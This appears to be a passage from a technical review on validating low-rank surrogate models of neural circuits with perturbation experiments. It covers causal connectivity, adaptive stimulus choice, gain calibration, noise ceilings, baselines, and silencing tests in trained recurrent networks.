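To summarise how neurons influence one another, Wagenmaker and colleagues define a causal connectivity matrix H. If a single pulse u arrives while the network is at rest, Hu is the response of each neuron added up over all later time steps. For a model with one time lag and no baseline, the pulse produces Bu, then ABu, then A²Bu and so on, so

$$H = (I + A + A^2 + \dots)B = (I-A)^{-1}B$$

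For example, suppose two neurons each keep half their activity from one step to the next, and neuron 1 also drives neuron 2 with a weight of 0.3. A pulse of size 1 to neuron 1 produces a total response of 2 in neuron 1 and 0.3 × 2/(1 − 0.5) = 1.2 in neuron 2. The 1.2 is an off-diagonal entry of H. In a larger network, such an entry would include the effects of every indirect route from one neuron to the other, so it is not the strength of a synapse.

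H also discards timing. A response of 1 that lasts two steps and a response of 0.2 that lasts ten steps give the same entry in H. A surrogate could therefore match H and still have the wrong time constants, which is a serious limitation when testing claims about memory.

For the continuous rank-one network with φ(x) = x, the equivalent matrix is

$$H = I + \frac{m n^{\top}}{N(1-\lambda)}$$

The identity matrix in H is the direct response, and the rest of H is the indirect response. Estimating H from stimulation therefore measures n directly, including the part that unperturbed activity does not determine. A low-rank model still requires stimulation in many directions, because the responses to a set of patterns determine n only within the span of those patterns.

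### Choosing the next stimulus

An experiment with 600 neurons offers far more possible groups than anyone could stimulate, so Wagenmaker and colleagues asked which stimuli reduce the error in H fastest. In the singular value decomposition of H, each right singular vector is a pattern of stimulation, and the corresponding left singular vector is the pattern of response it evokes. If H has rank r, stimulation orthogonal to the r leading right singular vectors has no effect. Finding those vectors requires stimulation in every direction, but once they are known, repeating the orthogonal stimuli wastes trials.

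Their analysis of the estimation error contains both considerations. For d neurons, the squared error depends mainly on

$$(d-r)\,\mathrm{tr}\big[(V^{\top}\Sigma V)^{-1}\big] + r\,\mathrm{tr}\big[\Sigma^{-1}\big], \qquad \Sigma = \sum_n u_n u_n^{\top}$$

where V contains the r leading right singular vectors, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and Σ measures how much stimulation each direction has received. The first term falls when more stimulation goes along V. The second falls when stimulation covers all directions.

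This formula also shows how many trials a better choice of stimuli can save. If stimuli can take any form and only their total squared strength is limited, the best design stimulates each direction in V with √(d/r) times as much energy as each of the others. With 600 neurons and rank 15, the factor is about six, and the design needs about a third fewer trials than even stimulation. As the rank becomes very small compared with the number of neurons, the design saves close to half the trials, but never more than half.

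V is unknown at the start, so the procedure works in rounds. After each round, it re-estimates H and computes two distributions of stimuli, one aimed at the estimated V and one that covers all directions evenly. It draws half of the next round's stimuli from each. The evenly spread stimuli protect against an early estimate of V that points in the wrong direction. Each round is twice as long as the one before.

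Wagenmaker and colleagues first tested the procedure on simulators, using low-rank models fitted to the four datasets. In three of the four, random or evenly spread stimulation needed 1.5 to 2 times as many trials as the procedure to reach a given error in the off-diagonal entries of H, and the gain was smaller in the fourth. The simulators were favourable cases because their coupling was low-rank by construction.

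The test on real responses used existing trials. All the trials of 20 randomly chosen patterns were held out, and the procedure chose the order in which to reveal the trials of the other 80. After each new trial, a model was refitted and its error was measured on the 20 held-out patterns. Over 20 random choices of held-out patterns, the procedure's order needed as few as half as many trials as a random order, but in the worst cases it did no better than random.

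The four main results rest on different models and different splits:

| Result | Model | Data used for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 35 predicts about as well as full rank | Four time lags, low-rank and full-rank | Windows around the trials of 5 held-out patterns |
| Predictions over several minutes | Four time lags, low-rank and full-rank | Last 20% of each recording, with no patterns held out |
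| 1.5 to 2 times fewer trials to estimate H | Direct regression for H with a low-rank constraint | A simulator whose true H is known |
| Up to 2 times fewer trials to predict real responses | One time lag, no low-rank constraint | All trials of 20 held-out patterns, in 20 random splits |

In the strictest split, with 20 held-out patterns, Wagenmaker and colleagues used low rank only to choose the trials. They found that ordinary least squares without a low-rank penalty worked best there, so this split did not test a low-rank surrogate. The evidence that a low-rank model predicts new patterns comes from the easier test, with 5 held-out patterns. In the real-data test, they also tried six values for the rank of V and reported the best result. This can help the chosen trial order but not the random one, although they say the results were not very sensitive to the rank.

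They regard the saving on real data as a lower bound, because an online experiment could stimulate any group of neurons, while the offline test could choose from only 80 groups. That is plausible, but an online run would also have to cope with changes in the animal during the session and refit the model quickly enough to guide the next trials.

### Adaptive experiments since 2024

Later work has mostly refined the rule in simulations. In *Active Learning of Neural Stimulation Dynamics for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Müller, Hennig and colleagues (2026) compared it with a rule that targets the connectivity matrix, using simulated networks of 100 neurons with three-dimensional dynamics. A hybrid of the two needed the fewest stimulations. Both existing rules failed in strongly non-normal networks. Müller and colleagues propose another method for these networks but have not yet tested it in an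 experiment. When they recorded only some of the neurons, the fitted model could overestimate or underestimate how non-normal the network was, and the connectivity error did not show this.

The number and variety of stimuli also matter. In simulations of a system with two stable states, Tolle and colleagues found that the accuracy of the recovered hidden variables rose from near chance without stimulation to nearly perfect with about 600 pulses. For a fixed number of pulses, varying their strength helped most, and irregular timing also helped. The worst combination was pulses of one strength at regular intervals, which many experiments use.

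In *Optimal photostimulation selection for iterative activity maps*, Morra, Fouke and colleagues (2026) tested adaptive choice of stimulation targets in larval zebrafish. Their method estimates the probability that stimulating a given target makes a given neuron respond, and favours targets for which this probability is near one half, since their effects are still uncertain. It also uses activity recorded before stimulation to predict which targets will be informative. In three fish, they compared methods on 21 combinations of five targets, with 12 trials for each combination. Using 5% of the trials, one version of their method came closer than an adapted low-rank method to the map made from all the trials.

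Five per cent of 252 trials is about 13, fewer than the number of combinations, so with that few trials the map must rely heavily on the guesses from earlier activity and on similarities between combinations. The method also reduces each response to yes or no, so it cannot supply the time courses that a recurrent surrogate needs. Like Wagenmaker and colleagues, Morra and colleagues replayed trials they had already collected.

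An adaptive procedure that targets directions that are important in the current surrogate will rarely stimulate the directions the surrogate wrongly omits. Test patterns chosen the same way would rarely reveal the omission, so it is safer to draw the test patterns at random before the adaptive part of the experiment begins, as Wagenmaker and colleagues did.

Researchers have run adaptive stimulation online, but with the different goal of controlling neural activity. *OMiSO* (Minai and colleagues, 2025) used a model that predicts the response to electrical microstimulation from the brain's state just before the pulse. It inverted the model to choose stimuli that would produce a desired pattern of activity, and updated the model with each new response during the experiment. It outperformed methods without these two features. A 2026 conference abstract, *A Framework for Closed-Loop All-Optical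 Control of Cortex-Wide Neural Dynamics*, reports preliminary success in steering activity with a linear model of the whole cortex. Such a controller needs accurate predictions only for the stimuli it uses, so it can succeed even if its model mispredicts most others.

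## Applying the perturbation to the surrogate and scoring its prediction

A held-out perturbation is a fair test only if the surrogate receives the same intervention as the reference system. This is easy when both are artificial networks. When the reference system is a brain, the researcher has to translate light or current into a change in the surrogate's rate equation, and how they do this can raise or lower the score even though the surrogate's connectivity stays the same.

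### Reproducing the intervention

While the light is on, the researcher silences a unit by holding its output φ(x_i) at the value that represents no firing. In a surrogate of raw firing rates, this value is zero. If the researcher subtracted each neuron's average time course before fitting, the value is below zero, so a neuron that averages 12 spikes per second at a given moment is held at the equivalent of −12.

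To excite units, the researcher adds an input to the rate equation:

$$\tau \frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_{j} J_{ij}\,\phi(x_j) + \sum_{s} I_i^{(s)} u_s(t) + b\,s_i\,w(t)$$

Here s_i is 1 for the stimulated units and 0 for the others, w(t) is the time course of the stimulus, and b is its gain.

Experimenters often silence a patch of cortex by exciting its inhibitory neurons, which then suppress their neighbours. Sourmpis and colleagues reproduced this in their models by injecting current into every inhibitory unit of one area. They had classified the recorded neurons by spike shape, counting fast-spiking cells as inhibitory. For the two earlier periods of the trial, they lowered the current gradually, because stopping it abruptly can make the suppressed units fire in a rebound.

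An ordinary low-rank surrogate cannot reliably reproduce this procedure. The effect of unit j on unit i has the sign of m_i n_j, so the same unit can excite some units and inhibit others. Driving the units that stand for inhibitory neurons might therefore excite the area. The researcher can constrain the signs during fitting, or clamp the excitatory units directly and assume that the light silenced them completely.

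Matching targets to units is easy when every stimulated neuron has its own unit in the surrogate, but harder when the surrogate combines recordings from several animals. Sourmpis and colleagues built a model of 1,500 neurons from recordings in 18 mice. Such a model can reproduce the inactivation of a whole area, but no experiment could stimulate a chosen set of its neurons together, because they come from different mice.

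Unrecorded neurons matter less for broad stimulation than for targeted stimulation. A surrogate fitted to 1% of a circuit exaggerates each unit's influence about a hundredfold. If light reaches half of the circuit, it also reaches about half of the recorded neurons, so driving the corresponding units changes the feedback by roughly the right amount. But if the light reaches only ten neurons, all of them recorded, the surrogate overestimates the change about a hundredfold.

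### Setting the strength of the stimulus

The researcher cannot estimate the gain b from ordinary activity, and the safest way to set it is to use the stimulated neurons' direct response. The researcher adjusts b until the surrogate's stimulated units respond as strongly as those neurons did, fixes it, and then scores the surrogate's predictions for the units that received no stimulation. This uses a little perturbation data, but only to learn how the light affects the neurons it targets.

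Even a direct response contains some feedback from the network. In a linear rank-one network of 500 units with λ = 0.9, feedback adds 30% to the response of 15 steadily stimulated units whose entries in m and n are all 1. After a tenth of τ, it has added less than 0.2%, so the earliest part of the response is nearly free of feedback, but calcium imaging at 20 frames a second is too slow to isolate that part. An alternative is to stimulate one of these units at a time, because feedback then adds only 2% even in the steady state.

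The calibration should use the same light intensity as the test. Luboeinski and Tchumatchenko (2020) found in simulations that a neuron's firing rate rises with light intensity and then saturates (*Nonlinear response characteristics of neural networks and single neurons undergoing optogenetic excitation*). A gain measured with weak light would therefore overestimate the effect of strong light.

*Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation* used simple measurements from only a few minutes of recordings to build retinal cell models that predicted most responses to combinations of electrodes. The measurements were each cell's spike waveform and its thresholds, the currents at which single electrodes made it fire on half of the attempts.

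Adjusting b on the responses that the test is supposed to score can make a wrong surrogate look right. In a linear rank-one network, the steady indirect response of unit i is

$$\Delta x_i = \frac{b\,m_i\,(n\cdot s)}{N(1-\lambda)}$$

Ordinary activity already determines m and λ, so the perturbation tests n·s. If the researcher chooses a new b for each stimulation pattern, b can compensate for any error in n·s, provided the surrogate predicts some response. In the earlier three-unit example, the surrogate with n_3 = 0.7 predicts that driving unit 3 raises unit 1 by 1.4, while the true increase is 4. Setting b to 2.86 corrects this, but the surrogate then predicts that unit 3 rises by 2.86 instead of 1, so checking the direct response exposes the error.

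A single gain for all patterns hides less error, because the surrogate must still predict their relative effects correctly. Sourmpis and colleagues chose the light power at which their model best reproduced the mice's recorded probability of licking, which was also the quantity they tested. This one shared setting could not by itself produce the right pattern of effects across six areas and three trial periods, but it could make the errors smaller than they would have been with a light power fixed in advance.

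The same problem affects readouts, which convert a surrogate's activity into behaviour or into the activity of recorded neurons. A linear readout with 50 weights can usually match the outcomes of 20 perturbations exactly, whatever the surrogate does. The researcher should fit the readout to unperturbed trials and then keep it fixed. Sourmpis and colleagues trained their readout of jaw movement together with the network on the unperturbed recordings. They used a separate classifier, trained on the animals' real jaw movements, to determine whether the model had licked. It was 94% accurate on real data.

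Scoring by correlation is similar to refitting the gain, because a correlation does not depend on the size of the predictions or on any constant error. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), predicted changes in two monkeys' behaviour correlated positively with the measured changes in the first experiment, although the measured changes were not significantly above zero on average. The model had some success in ranking the stimuli, but the correlation is no evidence that it predicted how much the behaviour would change.

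### Scoring the effect

The perturbation effect Δ is the perturbed activity minus its matched unperturbed counterpart. The surrogate's prediction, Δ̂, is the same difference between two runs of the surrogate. A simple score is

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum(\Delta-\hat\Delta)^2}{\sum\Delta^2}$$

where the sums run over units, time steps and perturbations. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction of no effect scores 0.

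Scoring the model on total activity is much more lenient. Suppose the perturbed activity has a variance of 100 and the mean-square effect is 4. A model that reproduces ordinary activity perfectly and predicts no effect has a mean-square error of 4. Its R² on total activity is 1 − 4/100 = 0.96, but its effect score is 0. A second model that predicts the effect exactly would have an R² of 1, so predicting the entire effect raises R² by only 0.04.

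Wagenmaker and colleagues scored their models of mouse motor cortex by the mean squared error on total activity. They also tested whether the models predicted when a neuron's fluorescence would cross a threshold, using the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for chance. Some crossings might have happened without the light, so this score also mixes the light's effect with ordinary activity.

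The effect of a perturbation has to be measured against what would have happened at the same moment without it, not against activity just before the stimulus. If a neuron's rate normally rises from 5 to 8 during a trial but reaches 9 with stimulation, the effect is 1, even though the rate has risen by 4 since stimulus onset. Change since onset can suit other questions. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses the change in force after a bump to a monkey's arm because it examines what neural activity reveals beyond the state just before the bump.

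In an artificial network, the researcher can isolate the perturbation's effect by running the perturbed and unperturbed trials from the same starting state with the same random noise. An animal's trial never repeats exactly, so the researcher has to compare averages over matched groups of trials.

Averages can miss the effect when trials fall into distinct types. If a circuit's activity is 10 on half of the trials and 0 on the rest, a surrogate that produces 5 on every trial matches the mean but not any individual trial. To detect this, Sourmpis and colleagues pair each simulated trial with a recorded one, choosing the pairs that minimize the total squared distance. The surrogate above would be off by 5 in every pair. Because this distance compares total activity, it needs its own baseline, such as the distance between the reference system's perturbed and unperturbed trials.

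The effect score also depends on the length of the scored period. In the earlier two-unit example, the true effect of a push fades with time constant τ, but the surrogate predicts a time constant of 9τ. The surrogate's effect score is 0.93 over the first 0.5τ but −2.5 over the first 5τ. Testing a claim about memory therefore requires a scored period long enough for the circuit to recover, and preferably a separate comparison of recovery times.

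### Noise ceilings

Even a perfect model cannot predict the noise in the measured responses. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the standard formula for the highest correlation a model can reach with an average of n trials. If σ_s² is the variance of the repeatable signal and σ_η² that of the noise on one trial, this ceiling is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_\eta^2/n}}$$

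The ceiling for R² is the square of this. A perturbation effect is the difference between two averages, so it contains the noise of both. With n_p perturbed and n_u unperturbed trials, and noise variances σ_p² and σ_u², its ceiling is

$$C = \frac{\sigma_\Delta^2}{\sigma_\Delta^2+\sigma_p^2/n_p+\sigma_u^2/n_u}$$

where σ_Δ² is the variance of the true effect (or its mean square, if the score compares predictions with zero).

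Suppose the effect variance is 4, the trial noise variance is 40, and there are 20 trials of each kind. Each average has a noise variance of 2, so their difference has a noise variance of 4 and the ceiling is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5. A score of 0.4 then means that the surrogate captured 80% of what any model could explain. For total activity with a variance of 100, the ceiling would be 100/(100 + 2), or about 0.98, so data can look almost free of noise even when noise makes up half the variance of the measured effect.

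More trials raise the ceiling slowly. Reaching 0.8 in this example takes 80 perturbed and 80 unperturbed trials. Adding only unperturbed trials, which are often easier to collect, helps less. With 20 perturbed and 200 unperturbed trials, the ceiling is 0.65.

The true effect variance is unknown in practice, so researchers estimate the ceiling from the data. One method splits the trials in half and correlates the two estimates of the effect. With 10 trials of each kind per half, the noise variance doubles to 8 and the expected correlation r is 4/12, or 0.33. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), corrects for each half having fewer trials than the full dataset and gives an estimated ceiling of 0.5. Researchers have to split the unperturbed trials as well, because if both halves use the same unperturbed average, they share its noise, which raises r to 0.6 and the estimated ceiling to 0.75.

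The corrected value, here 0.5, is a ceiling for R², so the highest possible correlation is √0.5, or 0.71. Maier and colleagues cite earlier work showing that researchers often mistake the corrected value itself for the highest possible correlation. If a surrogate's predictions correlate at 0.6 with the measured effects, that mistake gives a score of 0.6/0.5, or 120% of the maximum. The surrogate actually explains 0.36/0.5, or 72%, of the explainable variance.

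A second method estimates the noise from the spread between trials and subtracts it from the variance of the average. Maier and colleagues show that this underestimates the ceiling when the response differs from trial to trial, as when a light pulse has different effects in different brain states. The error is large with a few trials but shrinks as their number grows. For weak responses and short recordings, the method can also overestimate the ceiling, because it replaces negative estimates of the signal variance with zero but keeps the estimates that are too high.

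Weakly affected neurons can distort an average of normalised scores. In the example with 20 trials of each kind, a neuron with an effect variance of 0.1 has a ceiling of about 0.02, so a score of 0.05 reached by chance would count as more than 200% of the ceiling. It is safer to divide the total explained variance across all neurons by the total explainable variance.

### Baselines and indirect responses

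A positive effect score shows only that the surrogate did better than a prediction of no effect. Stronger baselines rule out other simple explanations.

| Baseline | What beating it rules out |
|---|---|
| No effect | The surrogate merely reproduced ordinary activity |
| Direct effect only | The score came entirely from the stimulated units |
| Mean effect of the fitted perturbations | The surrogate learned one typical response |
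| The same surrogate with shuffled stimulation targets | Any set of targets would have given the same prediction |
| A full-rank model fitted to the same data | The low-rank restriction made the prediction worse |

The direct effect alone can produce a high score. Suppose light raises the activity of 15 neurons by 10 each, and the other 585 change by a root-mean-square amount of 0.5. The squared effects total 1,500 in the stimulated neurons and about 146 in the rest. A model with no connections but the right gain would score 0.91 overall, even though it would score 0 on the indirect responses, which depend on the connectivity.

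Researchers should therefore report a separate score for indirect responses. Wagenmaker and colleagues did this for their detection measure. Sourmpis and colleagues separated indirect from direct responses in their simulated experiment by stimulating area B and judging the outcome only by the activity of area A. In a real brain, light can also reach neurons near the target, so it makes sense to leave close neighbours out of the indirect score.

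The sign of an indirect response is also informative. *Inferring neural circuit properties from optogenetic stimulation* describes recordings from macaque visual cortex in which light acted only on excitatory neurons. During the light, some neurons fired more and others less, and suppression followed when the light went off. The paper attributes the suppression during the light to strong feedback inhibition, whereas a model of direct effects alone would have predicted only increases.

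Shuffling the targets tests whether the surrogate captures which neurons matter. The researcher keeps the number of targets and the stimulus strength the same but chooses the units at random. If the entries of n average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the sum over 15 random targets varies by only about 5%. A surrogate of such a circuit would score almost as well with the wrong targets as with the right ones, so even an accurate prediction would provide little evidence about individual entries of n.

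The mean of the fitted effects requires perturbation data, so it is a natural baseline only in a new-pattern test. A surrogate fitted without perturbations may predict less accurately than this mean and still contain information about causes. When the low-rank surrogate predicts poorly, the full-rank model helps to explain why. If the full-rank model predicts the effects well, the rank restriction has probably removed a mode that the perturbation excites. If it also predicts poorly, the problem is more likely to be in the data or the assumed inputs.

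A ceiling and a baseline together give a fairer reading than either one alone. *How High Is 0.6?* recommends reading a score as a position between an explicit floor and a ceiling. A surrogate that scores 0.4 under a ceiling of 0.5 captures 80% of the explainable effect. If the best simple baseline scores 0.3, the surrogate covers only half the distance from that baseline to the ceiling.

### Agreement between equally good fits

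Surrogates fitted from different random initial weights can match ordinary activity equally well and still disagree about a perturbation, which shows that the data do not determine the response to it. Sourmpis and colleagues fitted standard sigmoidal networks, without a low-rank restriction, to a simulated two-area circuit from several random starts. The fits were almost equally good on unperturbed test trials, where their average distance from the circuit's activity was 0.16 ± 0.01 (95% confidence interval), but they differed widely on perturbed trials, where the average was 1.15 ± 1.07.

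Suppose the true effect is 4 and five surrogates predict −1, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Their mean squared error is 8. Their average prediction, 2, has a squared error of 4, and the other 4 is the variance between the surrogates. Averaging removes that variance, so the researcher can reasonably submit the average as the prediction. Seeing the result and then picking the surrogate that predicted 3 would be a form of fitting to the test data.

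A perturbation on which the surrogates disagree is also a good candidate for the next experiment, because the result will eliminate some of them. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a penalty on large weights or a gap in the recording can give every surrogate the same error.

### Benchmarks with known ground truth

Most shared benchmarks do not test perturbation effects. The Neural Latents Benchmark, which the survey *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026) describes as foundational, scores models on held-out recordings. One of its datasets includes bumps to a monkey's arm, but these are sensory events that do not directly control chosen neurons. Lueckmann and colleagues point out that benchmarks built on real recordings can only rank models against one another, because the true mechanism is unknown.

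*Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to what testing surrogates requires. It provides networks trained on five tasks, including memory and the control of a simulated arm, and converts their activity into artificial spikes. Researchers fit a model to the spikes and compare it with the original network. One score measures how well the model recovers the true firing rates. Another measures how much of the model's internal activity is a linear function of the original network's, and falls when the model has features that the network lacks. A third compares the inputs inferred by the model with the real ones.

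The first two scores can move in opposite directions. In a task that stores a memory in the timing of an oscillation, the firing-rate score rose from 0.68 to 0.77 with larger models, while the internal-activity score fell from 0.97 to 0.92. Someone choosing by fit alone would have picked the larger models, even though their internal activity was less accurate. In a simpler memory task, models that had to infer their inputs could reproduce the activity almost exactly without the stable states that held the memory in the original, because the inferred inputs held it instead.

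The toolkit does not score perturbation effects, although Versteeg and colleagues suggest using simulated perturbations to assess inputs better. Such a test should be fairly easy to add, because the toolkit includes the original networks and anyone can silence or drive their units. Versteeg and colleagues also note that low-rank networks would allow a direct comparison of the true and fitted rules of motion, which is harder for the type of network they used.

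*BrainDyn* (2026) simulated 1,000 spiking networks, perturbed individual neurons, and tested how well forecasting models trained only on unperturbed activity from other networks predicted the responses. But the models received the wiring diagram and 32 time bins of recent activity, 3 of which fell at or after the start of the perturbation. They were therefore predicting the rest of a response that had already begun, which is easier than predicting the whole response from the stimulus alone.

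### What should count as a pass

There appears to be no accepted threshold for a pass. García Alanis and colleagues propose evaluating models at three levels: the accuracy of their forecasts, the similarity of their dynamics, and their responses to inputs not used in calibration. The third level includes how quickly activity recovers and how the response changes with the strength of the input. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) recommends reporting performance under perturbation separately, because a model that is accurate within its calibration range may not be accurate outside it. Neither paper sets a passing score for surrogates.

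The grades below are this reference's own synthesis. Every passing grade assumes that the researcher fixed the gain and the readout before scoring, and each grade includes the requirements of the one above it.

| Grade | Requirement | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | Indirect responses predicted no better than by "no effect" or by shuffled targets | Describing ordinary activity |
| Weak pass | Both of those baselines beaten on indirect responses | Evidence that some of the coupling is right |
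| Predictive pass | At least 50% of the explainable indirect effect, and a better score than the mean or any weighted sum of known responses | Planning similar perturbations |
| Mechanistic pass | At least 80% in an unperturbed-only test, for more than one kind of perturbation and nearly all equally good fits, with recovery times within a factor of 1.5 | Supporting a claim about mechanism |

The percentages are judgements, and even the highest grade allows substantial error. A surrogate that explains 80% of the variance still has a typical error of √0.2, or about 45%, of the typical effect. At 50%, the error is about 71%. Recovery time has its own requirement because a surrogate can get it badly wrong and still score well over a brief scoring period. A surrogate that misses the top grade only because its fits disagree may still be useful, since more data could resolve the disagreement.

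The score's uncertainty should be estimated by resampling perturbations, not neurons. In a linear rank-one circuit, stimulating a new pattern changes all the indirectly affected neurons in fixed proportions, so 600 neurons give repeated measurements of one unknown number, n·s. Five held-out patterns therefore test only five such numbers, which a surrogate could predict well by luck.

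## Testing surrogates of trained networks

In a trained network, a researcher can silence any group of units that a surrogate picks out and check the surrogate's prediction directly. Valente and colleagues did this for context-dependent decision-making, a task in which a cue indicates which of two noisy signals the network should report. They fitted a rank-one surrogate to the activity of a full-rank network, used the fitted weights to choose units, and silenced those units in both networks. The fit used no perturbation data, so this was an unperturbed-only test.

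### LINT's inactivation test

Every unit in the surrogate has a fitted weight for each of the two context cues. Valente and colleagues defined one population as the 100 units with the largest weights for the first cue, ignoring sign. From the remaining units, they took the 100 with the largest weights for the second cue as the second population. An automatic clustering method gave very similar groups.

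Silencing either population in the surrogate ruined performance in one context and left performance in the other intact. Silencing the same units in the full-rank network had the same effect. After losing one population, both networks reported the same signal on every trial, regardless of the cue. Accuracy alone would not reveal this pattern, because the two signals vary independently. A network that always reports signal A is right about half the time in context B, as it would be if it were guessing.

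The surrogate's weights suggest a mechanism. In a rank-one network, a signal can influence the choice only by entering the recurrent loop through n. For small changes around a given state, signal s enters the loop with strength

$$g_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i\,I_i^{(s)}\,\phi'(x_i)$$

where φ′(x_i), the slope of φ, is the gain of unit i. In one population, the entries of n are correlated with the input weights for signal A, so these units carry signal A into the loop. The other population carries signal B. Each cue strongly drives the population that carries the irrelevant signal, which pushes those units onto the flat part of the hyperbolic tangent. If their inputs move from about 0 to about 2 or −2, their gain falls from 1 to 0.07, and the irrelevant signal enters the loop at only 7% of its former strength. Silencing the population blocks its signal in both contexts, so the network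 always reports the other one. Valente and colleagues found the same changes in gain in the full-rank network.

The cues also made this prediction easier to get right. Unperturbed activity generally leaves part of n undetermined, but here each cue makes one population less responsive while the other stays responsive, so comparing the two contexts shows how much each population contributes to the loop. The prediction can be right even if individual entries of n are wrong, because silencing 100 units at once tests only their combined contribution. The method can fail in other networks, as it did in Kim and colleagues' network of four cell types.

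### Hidden populations and missing controls

The two populations were clearly distinguishable in the surrogate's cue weights but not in those of the full-rank network. This is probably because a cue reaches each unit of the full-rank network both directly and through hundreds of recurrent connections, and the unit's gain depends on the total. The surrogate has a single recurrent mode, which it uses for the choice, so its fitted cue weights have to account for nearly all of the cue's effect on each unit, including the part that arrives through other units in the full-rank network.

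Valente and colleagues conclude that the surrogate was necessary to uncover the mechanism. In their results, the populations were not apparent from the original cue weights, but their ordinary activity differed visibly between the two contexts. A researcher might have found similar groups without fitting a surrogate, by comparing each unit's average activity between contexts. Silencing groups chosen this way would have been a demanding baseline.

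Valente and colleagues fitted surrogates to ten networks at each of three initial weight strengths, but they show the silencing experiment for only one network. They plot the accuracies and say the predicted effects were directly replicated, but give no score for how closely the predicted and actual effect sizes matched. They report no control in which they silenced random groups of 100 units.

Silencing random units as a control would probably not have overturned the result. If the network had 512 units, like others in the paper, a random hundred would include about 20 from each population. Silencing them would weaken both signals by about a fifth, which should rarely change the sign of the accumulated evidence. The two populations also serve as controls for each other, since silencing either one leaves performance in one context intact. A larger gap than the missing control is that accuracy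 is a coarse measure, and nobody scored the surrogate's predictions of how the remaining units' activity would change. The result therefore supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't meet the criteria for a predictive or mechanistic pass.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) uses a fuller set of controls, though without a low-rank surrogate. Its networks switch between two clusters of states, and a small set of "kick neurons" appears to trigger the switches. Suppressing these neurons, or the noise that other populations feed to them, stopped the switching, while manipulating neurons outside those populations did not. Each comparison used the same starting state and noise.

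For delayed match-to-sample, Valente and colleagues fitted a rank-two surrogate with four stable states, and its units fell into four clusters. They suggest that silencing experiments could check this account but did not run them. Silencing would be a harder and more informative test on this task because it is the one on which LINT recovered effective connectivity least accurately in networks of known rank.

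Silencing groups of units may be the wrong test for some networks. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looked for double dissociations, in which damage to one part impairs one task and damage to another part impairs a different task, in networks trained on 11 tasks. For one pair of unrelated tasks, in networks with a smooth rectifying transfer function, removing units gave a dissociation index of 0.59 and removing orthogonal directions of activity gave 0.73. With the hyperbolic tangent, removing units gave an index of 0.00, and a search for better groupings raised it to only 0.08, although removing directions still revealed separate functions. A surrogate of such a network could have the right mechanism and still offer no useful group of units to silence, so the test would have to act on directions that span many units.

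### Latent circuit inference

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, tested a surrogate by perturbing such directions. Their reference networks had 50 units, 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory, and learned to judge either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Instead of one unit per neuron, the surrogate had eight nodes: two for the contexts, two for the directions of motion, two for the colours and two for the choices. With time measured in units of τ, it follows

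$$y = Qx, \qquad \dot{x} = -x + f(wx + w_{\text{in}}u), \qquad z = w_{\text{out}}x$$

Here x is the activity of the eight nodes, u the task inputs, z the outputs and y the activity of the 50 units. The function f sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each column q_i of the 50 × 8 matrix Q describes how node i's activity spreads over the units, and the columns are orthogonal with length 1. The optimiser adjusts Q and all the weights to reproduce both the network's activity and its outputs, whereas LINT fits activity alone. The fitted model reached an R² of 0.96 on new trials.

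The model also gives a relation between the small circuit's connectivity w and the large network's connectivity W. If y = Qx throughout a trial, then ẏ = Qẋ. Substituting the two rate equations and multiplying by Qᵀ, with QᵀQ equal to the identity matrix, gives

$$Q^{\top} f(WQx + W_{\text{in}}u) = f(wx + w_{\text{in}}u)$$

When every unit and node has a positive input, f has no effect and drops out. Equating the terms in x then gives

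$$Q^{\top}WQ = w$$

Each connection in the small circuit is therefore a weighted sum of all 2,500 entries in W. The last step assumes that x and u can vary freely in every direction. They probably do not during the task, so Langdon and Engel expect the relation to hold only approximately. They computed QᵀWQ from the true connectivity and found a correlation of 0.89 with the fitted w. This is good evidence that the fit recovered real structure, because the fit never used W. However, the evidence is limited to the eight dimensions covered by Q, and two networks with the same QᵀWQ could respond differently to stimulation outside those dimensions.

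### Perturbing connections and activity

The relation also shows how to change the large network to match a change in the small circuit. To add δ to the connection from node j to node i, the researcher adds the rank-one matrix δq_i q_jᵀ to W. Suppose a context node is spread evenly over units 1 and 2, and a sensory node over units 3 and 4, so that q_1 = (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and q_2 = (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2. If the context node inhibits the sensory node with weight −0.8, changing that weight to −0.4 means adding 0.2 to each of the four connections from units 1 and 2 to units 3 and 4.

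In the fitted circuit, each sensory node excites the choice it supports, and each context node inhibits the sensory nodes that are irrelevant in that context. Langdon and Engel tested both parts of this account:

| Change to the connectivity | Predicted behaviour | Behaviour of the 50-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes | Colour influences choices on motion trials | As predicted |
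| Weaker excitation from the red node to the right-choice node | Fewer right choices on colour trials | As predicted |

They call the effects similar in the two systems but report neither a score for the match nor a control with random rank-one changes of the same size. The control would matter because many changes to W might impair performance on colour trials. The first prediction is harder to satisfy by accident because it specifies which irrelevant feature should start to influence choices and in which context.

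A third test used stimulation and had a better control. Langdon and Engel trained a linear decoder to estimate the strength of the motion signal from the units' activity (R² = 0.53). The decoder's weights define a direction along which activity represents motion in both contexts. Stimulating the network along this direction barely affected its choices, but stimulation of the same magnitude along the surrogate's motion axis shifted choices on motion trials towards the side the axis represented. Activity along a direction can therefore contain information about a stimulus without driving behaviour, and the surrogate could be used to tell the two apart while the decoder could not. The surrogate also gives a numerical prediction that any stimulus s should push its nodes by Qᵀs, but Langdon and Engel did not score the measured shifts against such predictions.

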